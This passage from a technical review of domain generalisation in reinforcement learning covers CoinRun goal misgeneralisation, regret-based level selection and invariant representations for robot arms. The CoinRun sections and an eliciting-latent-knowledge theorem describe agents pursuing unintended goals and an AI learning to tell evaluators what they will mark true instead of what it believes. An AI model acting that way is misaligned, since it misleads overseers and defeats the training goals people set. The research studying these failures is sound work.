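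In their example, a hidden quantity determines which of two actions is better. A visible measurement rises with it in training (a coefficient of 1) but falls with it at test time (−1), so a policy that relies on the measurement then chooses the wrong action. If the coefficient had only dropped to 0.5, the measurement would still have helped. Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that an invariant policy has the best worst-case reward if the possible domains include ones where such measurements carry no information about the hidden quantity. When domains change less than this, a policy that uses the measurements may do better in all of them. The learner can't tell from the training data which case applies, because the answer depends on domains it hasn't seen.

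The case for discarding domain-specific information is strongest when the rules of motion do not change. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models, which predict the results of actions, in one room of a grid world and tested them in others. Moving forward followed the same rule in every room. Models given the agent's global coordinates made larger errors in new rooms, even in an exact copy of the first room placed elsewhere. Models given distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable. But Mesbah and Wu chose these distances by hand to be insensitive to location, and the models' own learned representations did not reliably remove information about location.

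When the physics changes between environments, a model needs the kind of domain information that MISA and DARL use domain labels to remove. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of grouping to extract that information. It adds a physics descriptor to a world model that predicts from camera images. The descriptor is a short list of numbers that a network computes from a clip of the robot interacting with the scene. In training, the clip and the events to be predicted came from different episodes with the same physics, so the clip was useful mainly as evidence about that physics.

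The model trained on 135 physical configurations and planned actions in 15 new ones, with 75 test tasks for each problem.

| Problem | What varied | Success without descriptor (%) | With descriptor (%) | With true physical values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 53.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
| Move a two-jointed arm | Joint damping | 52.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| Bounce a ball into a cup | Energy lost in the bounce | 44.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
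| Slide a puck to a target | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7 | 56.0 | 66.7 |

The gains on the first two problems are only seven tasks each, so they could be partly chance, but the gains on the last two are too large for that. The method is not domain generalisation in the strict sense, because the robot collects data in the test domain before it starts the task. It also assumes that the physics stays constant and that the clip includes contact or movement that reveals the physics.

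Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, applied a similar idea to a policy for a real robot arm that pushes a box. After training in simulations with randomly varied physics, the policy received an estimate of the physical conditions based on recent movements. It did better than a policy without the estimate in every setting they tested, but the best way to train the estimator depended on the task.

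Giving the policy information about the domain can also bring back the original problem. Beukman and colleagues trained policies to balance poles of different lengths, and added irrelevant numbers to the context that were always 1 in training and 0 at test time. When the policy received the context as ordinary extra inputs, one irrelevant number made little difference, but performance dropped sharply with more of them. Performance held up much better, even with 100 irrelevant numbers, when a second network used the context to set some of the policy's weights. Premise 2 failed because the irrelevant numbers never varied in training, and adding more pole lengths would not have fixed that.

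## CoinRun: thousands of levels that share one misleading cue

A feature that never varies in training can mislead an agent even with a hundred thousand training domains. The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like. But the standard program always puts the coin at the right end of the level, so an agent can succeed by running there without learning anything about coins.

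### More levels, better scores

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on unfamiliar levels. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image centred on its character. It earns a reward only for collecting the coin, and the level ends if it hits an obstacle or takes 1,000 steps. Each level counts as a domain here, with its own layout but the same rules and reward as the others.

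They trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them without further training on new levels generated by the same program. The table gives the average success rates over five runs for the better of their two main networks.

| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
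| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels failed on a third of new levels. Training on 16,000 levels almost eliminated the gap between performance on training levels and new ones, though a weaker network trained on the same number solved only 87.6% of new levels.

CoinRun then became the first game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number even improved scores on the training levels, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the mixture of levels acting as a curriculum. Agents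 trained on one fixed sequence of levels instead seemed to progress, but learned almost nothing that helped with levels in a random order.

These results are good evidence for training on many domains. But the new levels came from the same program as the training levels, so they differed only in features that had already varied in training.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place.

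| Feature | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Background and graphics | Vary | Vary |
| Number and type of platform sections | Vary | Vary |
| Positions of crates | Vary | Vary |
| Positions and types of obstacles | Vary | Vary |
| Starting point | Left-hand end | Left-hand end |
| Source of reward | Coin only | Coin only |
| Position of the coin | Right-hand end | Random |

The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new domain but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

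Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and the other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability averaged over policies with no assumed goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the test reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

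This test gave the expected results in a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The evidence from CoinRun therefore comes from the agents' behavior.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often, because the coin is sometimes in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A script that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

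In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so the coin had almost no influence on its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than the team estimated for a policy that ignored it completely, so the coin may have influenced those agents weakly.

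"Go to the end" could mean running right or running to the wall next to the coin's usual position. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. But the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and they didn't discernibly change when a coin was present. The policy and the critic had come to depend on different cues, even though they trained together on the same levels.

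### Why an invariance penalty would keep the cue

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might reduce goal misgeneralisation. This could work if the coin's position varies between training environments, but not if the coin is always at the end of the level.

Write $c$ for the position of the coin and $w$ for the position of the end of the level, treating the coin and the wall beside it as one place. Let $\pi_c$ be a policy that goes to $c$, and $\pi_w$ one that goes to $w$ by the same rule. Since $c=w$ in every training level, the two policies take the same actions and earn the same return:

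$$R^e(\pi_c)=R^e(\pi_w)\qquad\text{for every training level } e.$$

The constraint in invariant policy optimisation depends only on returns in the training domains, so if "reach the coin" satisfies it, "go to the end" does too. The gradient penalty in invariant risk minimisation has the same limitation, because a prediction based on $w$ has the same loss in each domain as one based on $c$. Increasing the penalty's weight or adding more levels of the same kind would not help. With the coloured digits, by contrast, the penalty could use a difference between the training domains.

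Alignment would not remove the cue either. A domain classifier cannot use the end wall to tell levels apart if every level has one, so training against the classifier does not push the encoder to discard the wall. Premise 1 holds, because reaching the coin is the right goal in every level, but premise 2 fails. Even the weaker form of premise 3 fails, because the link between the coin and the end of the level is equally strong in every training domain.

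In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem with the same structure for a different task, in which an AI system learns to answer questions from human feedback. The system could learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators are always right during training, both policies get perfect scores. The theorem is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee the honest policy.

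Moving the coin away from the end in a few levels makes going to the coin earn more reward than going to the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use this difference without dividing the levels into domains, but an invariance penalty may not detect it. Suppose engineers move the coin in 2% of levels, then divide all the levels at random into two domains. The end of the level predicts the coin's position equally well in both domains, so the relation still looks invariant. The penalty could detect the change if the engineers put the altered levels in a separate domain.

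### How much variation is enough

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that larger shares helped more. They used ordinary PPO without an invariance penalty. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere, so training did not have to cover the whole range of test positions.

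Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, set in mazes, needed more variation in training. A mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and at test it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner first is only a short detour when the cheese is nearby.

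Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition for when the variation may be too rare. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can fall well short on the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, with the rest giving no evidence against the wrong goal, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If

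$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can pass as a solution, because failing on every distinguishing level lowers its average by at most $\alpha$. For example, if the cheese has moved in 1% of levels, ignoring it costs at most 0.01. The condition concerns the share of distinguishing levels, so a thousand of them among 100,000 are no better than ten among 1,000. It shows that the wrong policy is possible, but not that training will find it.

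Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze tasks that used simple grids instead of images. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels taught agents the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not carry over to every task.

They also tested methods that choose training levels by the agent's regret, which is how far its expected return $V$ in a level $\theta$ falls below the best possible:

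$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Training on high-regret levels therefore makes the rare, informative levels more common. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

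In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest method edited levels to make similar ones and used the exact best return for each. It worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. The best return is rarely known in practice, though. When the same method estimated it from the agent's own past returns, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests, where the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance.

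If no training level distinguished the intended goal from the misleading cue, these methods worked only if their edits could create one that did. They also need the reward to be correct in such levels. Choosing levels by regret can make good use of a little variation, but someone still has to supply that variation or a way to generate it.

### Which cue the agent follows

When two cues fit the training data equally well, which one the network relies on depends on its design and the training process. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape.

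Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and swapping the order of the stages could change the result considerably. The two studies used different mazes and objects, so there may be no general preference for either cue.

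But the choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few variables that change during simulated training. The model predicted well even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. Such predictions could help engineers anticipate a wrong goal, but so far the evidence comes from small mazes in which the relevant features could be listed in advance.

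### Detecting the ambiguity

One way to find a misleading cue is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent with a decision tree as its policy, which learned to cross a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved the task consistently, but its rules showed that it had not learned the general goal.

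Another approach is to change the task and see whether performance drops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) offers more than 224 variations of Atari games. Most make the game simpler, so people should do at least as well as before. A lower score from an agent suggests that it relied on a shortcut. The tester still has to think of the right feature to change.

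An agent might instead ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun, with a second agent trained on moved coins as the expert. Asking for help improved results, but an agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next action did so mostly at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked, at best, about as well as asking at random.

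Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to determine when to request help. One received the game image and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible, and never when it wasn't. The other received the original agent's internal representation. It requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's representation contained little or no information about the coin. If so, an encoder trained on the original training levels can discard the feature that the agent needs when the coin is placed elsewhere.

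In a wider comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods for learning when to hand over control, in 19 environments including Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

A learner can also keep several explanations of the training data until it has evidence to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this for classifiers, on datasets where a misleading cue predicts every training label. It trains a small set of classifiers to differ from one another, then uses additional data to choose among them.

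Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their system collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards. It then produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. After further training towards that goal in the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got the coin in 65.4%.

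Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The agent also trained in levels with moved coins, so this was closer to domain adaptation than to zero-shot generalisation. Images from those levels distinguished the two goals, which adding more of the original training levels could not have done.

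## Goal-reaching robot arms: when the agent visits different states in each domain

In CoinRun, the level generator created a misleading link between the coin and the end of the level. A reinforcement learning agent can also create such a link through its own behaviour, even if every domain has the same dynamics, goals and starting positions. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for simulated robot arms that act from images.

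The agents are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy receives an image of the current scene and another of the scene it should produce. For the arm with the mug, the second image might show the mug on a shelf. The domains belong to one block MDP, so they differ only in appearance. The domain generalisation argument should work best in this setting.

### Four sources of error in a new domain

Han and colleagues bound how far a policy $\pi$ can fall short of the best possible policy in a test domain $t$. Leaving out constant factors, the bound has four terms:

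$$\text{shortfall in }t\ \lesssim\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(\pi)\;+\;\lambda\;+\;\delta\;+\;\min_{\rho\in B_\delta}d_\Pi(\rho,\rho_t).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training domains, $\Pi$ is the class of policies the network can represent, and $\rho_t$ is the distribution of images and goals the agent encounters in the test domain.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average of $\varepsilon_i(\pi)$ | How often the policy acts wrongly in the training domains |
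| $\lambda$ | How often the best single policy in the class acts wrongly across the training and test domains |
| $\delta$ | The largest distance between any two training domains |
| Minimum of $d_\Pi(\rho,\rho_t)$ | The distance from the training domains to the test domain |

The distances depend on the policy class. Two domains are far apart if some pair of policies in the class mostly agrees in one and mostly disagrees in the other:

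$$d_\Pi(\rho,\rho')=\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi}\big|\Pr_\rho(\pi\neq\pi')-\Pr_{\rho'}(\pi\neq\pi')\big|.$$

The distance between the red and blue rooms is zero if no policy in the class responds to wall colour and the arm visits the same states equally often in both. If the class includes policies that respond to colour, the distance between the same two rooms can be large.

The bound comes from applying the triangle inequality several times. Let $\pi'$ be the best single policy for all the domains. In the test domain, $\pi$ errs only where it disagrees with $\pi'$ or where $\pi'$ is wrong. The two policies disagree in the test domain at most as often as they do in training domain $i$, plus the distance between those domains. Their disagreement in domain $i$ is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the first two terms and a distance from domain $i$ to the test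 domain.

The last step bounds that distance using the triangle inequality. The set $B_\delta$ contains every distribution within $\delta$ of all the training domains, including every mixture of those domains. For any $\rho$ in $B_\delta$, the distance from domain $i$ to the test domain is at most $\delta + d_\Pi(\rho,\rho_t)$, where $\delta$ bounds the distance from domain $i$ to $\rho$ and $d_\Pi(\rho,\rho_t)$ is the distance from $\rho$ to the test domain.

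### Why variety alone may not help

More varied training domains enlarge $B_\delta$, so some distribution in it is likely to lie closer to the test domain, but they also increase $\delta$. These two effects can cancel. Suppose the domains lie along a line, with training domains at 0 and 0.1 and a test domain at 0.5. Then $\delta$ is 0.1 and the nearest point in $B_\delta$ is 0.4 from the test domain, so the two terms add up to 0.5. Moving the second training domain to 0.4 reduces that distance to 0.1 but raises $\delta$ to 0.4, so the total is still 0.5.

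An aligned encoder could remove this conflict. If the policy acts only on the encoder's output, and the training domains look the same after encoding, $\delta$ is zero however different the original images were. The engineers could then add more varied rooms without increasing the third term. They would still rely on the encoder to align the new room with the old ones, because the bound includes the distance to the new room but does not guarantee that it is small.

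Changing the encoder also changes which policies are available, so alignment can reduce $\delta$ while making $\lambda$ much larger. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where the input is a single number. In one domain, the numbers are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ have label 1. In the other, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains.

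Suppose the encoder adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But the upper half has label 1 in the first domain and label 0 in the second. A classifier that labels a number correctly in one domain therefore mislabels it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Before alignment, a classifier could achieve zero total error.

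### A gripper that holds the mug more often in one room

Zhao and colleagues' example depends on training happening to produce a bad encoder, but if the agent visits different states in each domain, every encoder that matches the distributions has a problem.

The arm from the earlier example makes faster progress in the red room, perhaps because its encoder still responds to the walls. Suppose the gripper holds the mug in 80% of frames from the red room and 20% of frames from the blue room, and every image clearly shows whether it does. The engineers train the encoder until its outputs have the same distribution in both rooms. They use a readout, which is some function of those outputs, to tell whether the gripper holds the mug.

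Let $p$ be the share of frames for which the readout answers "holding". Because the encoder's outputs have the same distribution in both rooms, $p$ is the same in both. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_{\text{red}}&\ge |0.8-p|,\\
\mathrm{err}_{\text{blue}}&\ge |p-0.2|,\\
\tfrac12(\mathrm{err}_{\text{red}}+\mathrm{err}_{\text{blue}})&\ge \tfrac12(0.8-0.2)=0.3.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines hold because a readout's error rate is at least the difference between how often it outputs "holding" and how often that is the correct output. The third line adds the first two. A better readout can shift errors from one room to the other, but it can't reduce the sum of the two error rates below 60 percentage points.

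| Frames labelled "holding" (%) | Least possible error, red room (%) | Least possible error, blue room (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved the general result in the context of fairness. Its domains are groups of people, and the encoder is meant to hide which group a person belongs to. If it does so and a label is more common in one group than in the other, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in frequency. At least one group's error rate is therefore half that difference or more. If the distributions match only approximately, the limit is weaker but still applies. In the mug example, if the readout's share of "holding" answers differs by up to 10 percentage points between the rooms, the two rooms' error rates still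 add up to at least 50 points.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of this kind for domain adaptation. Theirs uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it covers imperfect alignment directly:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{red}}+\mathrm{err}_{\text{blue}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_{\text{red}},Y_{\text{blue}})-d_{JS}(Z_{\text{red}},Z_{\text{blue}})\big)^2,$$

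where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the representation, and the first distance is at least as large as the second. For perfectly matched representations in the mug example, this guarantees an average error of only about 7%, so Zhao and Gordon's argument is much sharper here. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. In their example with numbers on a line, both labels are equally common in each domain, so the bound is zero even though the true total is 100%.

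The domain classifiers in MISA and DARL have this problem. Even if the encoder represented only whether the gripper holds the mug, a classifier could predict the room correctly 80% of the time, so training the encoder against the classifier would move it away from that ideal representation.

Supervised experiments show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to adapt digit classifiers between three datasets whose digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy in the test domain rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the labelled training data kept rising. The theory predicts this when training aligns the domains' features too closely, although unstable training against a domain classifier could also contribute. In robotics, *DIRL* (2020) identifies the same weakness in methods that transfer a policy from simulation to a real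 robot by matching overall distributions.

The damage also affects the data an agent collects later. If the encoder fails to distinguish holding the mug from not holding it, the policy may direct the arm to grip a mug it is already holding.

### Perfect alignment

Han and colleagues define the encoder that the argument needs. Write $s(x)$ for the hidden state that produced image $x$. An encoder $\phi$ is a perfect alignment if, for all images $x$ and $x'$ from the training domains,

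$$\phi(x)=\phi(x')\quad\text{exactly when}\quad s(x)=s(x').$$

The same state must have the same representation in every room, and different states must have different representations. Aligning the distributions ensures neither, because it can match pictures of a held mug in one room to pictures of an empty gripper in another, as long as the overall frequencies agree.

A policy that acts on a perfectly aligned representation does the same thing in the same state in every training domain. Because the dynamics and starting positions are also the same, it visits each state equally often in each domain, and $\delta$ falls to zero. The encoder has not merged any states, so the policy can still be optimal in the training domains. Matching the overall distributions would now do no harm, but an agent can't rely on these conditions while its encoder is still imperfect.

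### Replaying the same actions

Han and colleagues break this circle by changing how the agent collects some of its data. Their procedure, aligned sampling, works as follows:

1. Choose a sequence of actions, such as one that the agent has just carried out in the red room.
2. Start every training domain from the same hidden state.
3. Carry out the same sequence in each domain, whatever the images show.
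4. Compare the images that follow the same actions.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the same 20 actions leave the arm and mug in the same place in the red room and the blue one, so the two images differ only in appearance. The original action sequence may have depended on the red wall, but this doesn't matter because every room receives the same sequence.

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni et al., 2021) gives theoretical support for fixing the actions in advance. It separates the part of the world that the agent can control from irrelevant factors that change on their own. A sequence of actions chosen before the interaction can't depend on the irrelevant factors, but a policy that reacts to them can make the two parts statistically dependent. In the paper's example, each part is a single bit, and the two bits are no longer independent after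 one action. A policy that moved the mug left in front of a red wall and right in front of a blue one would likewise make the mug's position depend on the wall's color.

The full method is called PA-SkewFit, where PA stands for perfect alignment. It builds on Skew-Fit, a goal-conditioned method in which the agent practises reaching scenes it has already encountered and favours rare ones. PA-SkewFit adds two losses for the encoder. The first uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of two batches. For replayed images from the red and blue rooms it has the form

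$$\Big\|\operatorname{mean}_{\text{red}}\psi(\phi(x))-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{blue}}\psi(\phi(x))\Big\|^2,$$

where $\psi$ turns the representation into a longer list of features, so that the comparison covers more than the simple averages. The second loss pushes the representations of different states apart.

An encoder could satisfy the first loss alone by giving the same output for every image, or the second alone while still encoding information about the wall. Replay makes the two losses compatible because the arm visits the same states in both rooms during these sequences, so the encoder can match the representations without confusing different states. Aligned sampling therefore makes premise 3 true by design for this part of the data.

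### Four tasks and three training domains

Han and colleagues tested PA-SkewFit on four tasks for a simulated arm: reaching a point, opening a door, pushing an object and picking one up. They trained the agents in three domains with different still backgrounds and tested them in new ones, running each experiment with seven random seeds. The comparison included MISA, the bisimulation method DBC, image augmentation and an oracle as a reference for achievable performance.

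PA-SkewFit improved on the baselines by 50% in the new domains. This result is more dependable than DARL's because it comes from seven seeds rather than three. The four tasks also involve different kinds of contact with objects. But the baselines differ from PA-SkewFit in several ways, so it is unclear from the gain alone what caused it.

An experiment without aligned sampling gives better evidence. Its encoder learned from data that the policy had collected separately in each domain. The encoder mixed up different states, and the agent failed even in the training domains. This fits the lower bound, which limits accuracy in the domains whose representations the encoder matches. The agent had lost information it needed in every domain, which is a different problem from learning to rely on red walls and then failing in a green room.

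It also shows why good results from alignment in one experiment may not carry over to another. DARL's gradient reversal worked on four control tasks without replay. Perhaps its policies visited similar states with each background, so matching the distributions conflicted little with preserving the state. An arm that has mastered a task in one room but not yet in another visits less similar states, so the conflict would be greater.

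### What replay requires

The states match only if the same actions have the same effects. If each step has a 1% chance of an accident, such as a slipping grip, two runs of 50 steps will both avoid accidents only 37% of the time. Comparing batches instead of single images helps, because the same accidents are equally likely in every room and the distributions of states therefore still match. But matching distributions doesn't establish which image in one room corresponds to which in another, so an encoder could match a dropped mug to a held one if the two outcomes were equally common. Picking up an object was the more random of Han and colleagues' tasks, and their encoder made larger errors on it.

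The starting states must also match. If the mug starts on the left in the red room and on the right in the blue one, replay produces the same mismatch at every step, and more data does not average it out. A simulator can reset both scenes exactly, but with real robots, a person or a machine has to put the mug back in the same position each time.

A difference in physics between domains would be worse than a careless reset. Replay would treat a 20 cm slide on the smooth table and a 10 cm slide on the rough one as the same state, so the encoder would learn to ignore the distance that the arm has to control. The block MDP assumes that the physics is the same in every domain.

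Replay also requires domain labels, so that the learner knows which images to compare, and extra interaction, because each action sequence has to run in every room. Han and colleagues used replay for between a sixth and a third of the data, so most of the agent's experience could still come from its own policy. However, replay gives direct evidence about which images match only for the states that the replayed sequences reach. The training backgrounds in their experiments were also static. In a room where people walk past the camera, two runs of the same actions would differ in irrelevant events as well as in the walls.

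Logged data are the hardest case because the learner has to find corresponding states among existing recordings. If two laboratories recorded different robots in different years, nobody can repeat the first robot's actions in the second laboratory under the original conditions.

### Visiting more states in each domain

Some later methods reduce the difference between the domains' state distributions without replaying anything. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid shaped like a cross, with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm of the cross. An agent that always takes the shortest path never leaves its starting arm, so the colour perfectly predicts the best move.

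The agent can break the link by visiting the other arms, since a path also connects their ends. Explore-Go therefore begins each episode with a random number of steps in which the agent ignores the reward and explores. An ordinary learning algorithm then starts from wherever the agent ended up and trains only on what happens afterwards, which suits algorithms such as PPO that need data from their current policy.

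Across all the states the agent can reach, each colour appears with every best move. Averaged over 100 seeds, PPO with Explore-Go generalised to a completely new background colour, while ordinary PPO did not. Weltevrede and colleagues also report better generalisation on Procgen. Explore-Go does not need domain labels or identical starting states, and it does not have to reproduce a sequence exactly.

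Wider exploration may not make the frequencies match. If it changed the share of frames with a held mug from 80% in one domain and 20% in the other to 60% and 40%, an encoder with perfectly matched outputs would still have an average error of at least 10%. This limit does not apply directly to Explore-Go, which does not force the outputs to match. It relies on the ordinary learner to ignore a colour that no longer predicts the best move. Exploration also can't help if the arm can't reach some states in one domain, for instance because a shelf blocks it in the blue room.

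Another option is to leave the state frequencies alone and choose a condition that allows them to differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) proposes aligning the representations separately for each label. In the mug example, the encoder would match pictures of a held mug across rooms, however common they were in each. An agent usually has no labels for its hidden states, but replay supplies similar groups, because images that follow the same actions from the same start should show the same state.

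Demonstrations provide the expert's actions as labels, which makes a different condition possible. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) looks for a representation whose relation to the expert's action is the same in every domain. Like the constraint in invariant risk minimisation, this allows some states to be more common in one domain than in another. It requires the domains to differ in parts of the observation that do not cause the expert's actions. The condition no longer holds if the expert grips differently because the table is slippery.

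### Matching recorded demonstrations

In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) train a policy to copy logged demonstrations, using up to 1,000 simulated runs of a task and 10 to 25 runs on a real arm. The simulated runs cover many starting positions that the real ones do not. Matching the two sets completely would therefore pair some simulated states with real states that do not correspond to them.

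Their method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair the contents of two collections. In ordinary optimal transport, every item has to go somewhere. With a held mug in 80% of red frames and 20% of blue ones, at least 60% of the pairs would join a held mug to an empty gripper. This is the same 60% as in the lower bound. Cheng and colleagues instead use an unbalanced version, which can leave items partly or wholly unpaired:

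$$\min_{T\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}+\epsilon\,\Omega(T)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(T\mathbf 1\,\|\,p)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(T^{\top}\mathbf 1\,\|\,q).$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is how strongly the plan pairs simulated frame $i$ with real frame $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of that pair. The $\Omega$ term makes the problem easier to solve. The last two terms penalise departures from the frames' original weights, $p$ and $q$, using KL, which measures the difference between two distributions. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the penalty for leaving a frame out.

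The cost function combines the distance between two representations with the distance between the arm's poses. The poses come from the robot's own sensors, so they are much the same in simulation and reality and roughly indicate which states correspond. Cheng and colleagues also choose pairs of runs with similar movements, allowing for differences in speed, before drawing frames from them. Otherwise, a small batch might contain the beginning of one run and the end of another, with no corresponding states to pair.

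They first tested the method on transfer between two simulated domains. The table gives average success rates over six combinations of task and domain change, with 3D point clouds instead of images as input. The last column covers starting positions that were demonstrated only in the first domain.

| Method | Second domain, familiar starts (%) | Second domain, new starts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second domain's data only | 38 | 0 |
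| MMD matching | 46 | 40 |
| Training on the mixed data | 62 | 47 |
| Unbalanced optimal transport | 68 | 59 |

MMD matching did worse than mixing the data, as one would expect if matching all states pairs some that do not correspond. The gain from unbalanced transport over mixed training was twice as large for new starts as for familiar ones. With images as input, unbalanced transport's success rate from new starts averaged about 63% when textures differed, compared with 51% for mixed training. When the camera viewpoint differed, the averages were about 11% and 6%.

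On the real arm, policies that used pictures succeeded in 40% of attempts under conditions absent from the real demonstrations, such as new object positions and textures, compared with 10% for mixed training. The gain is substantial, but this is domain adaptation, because the learner has demonstrations from the real robot.

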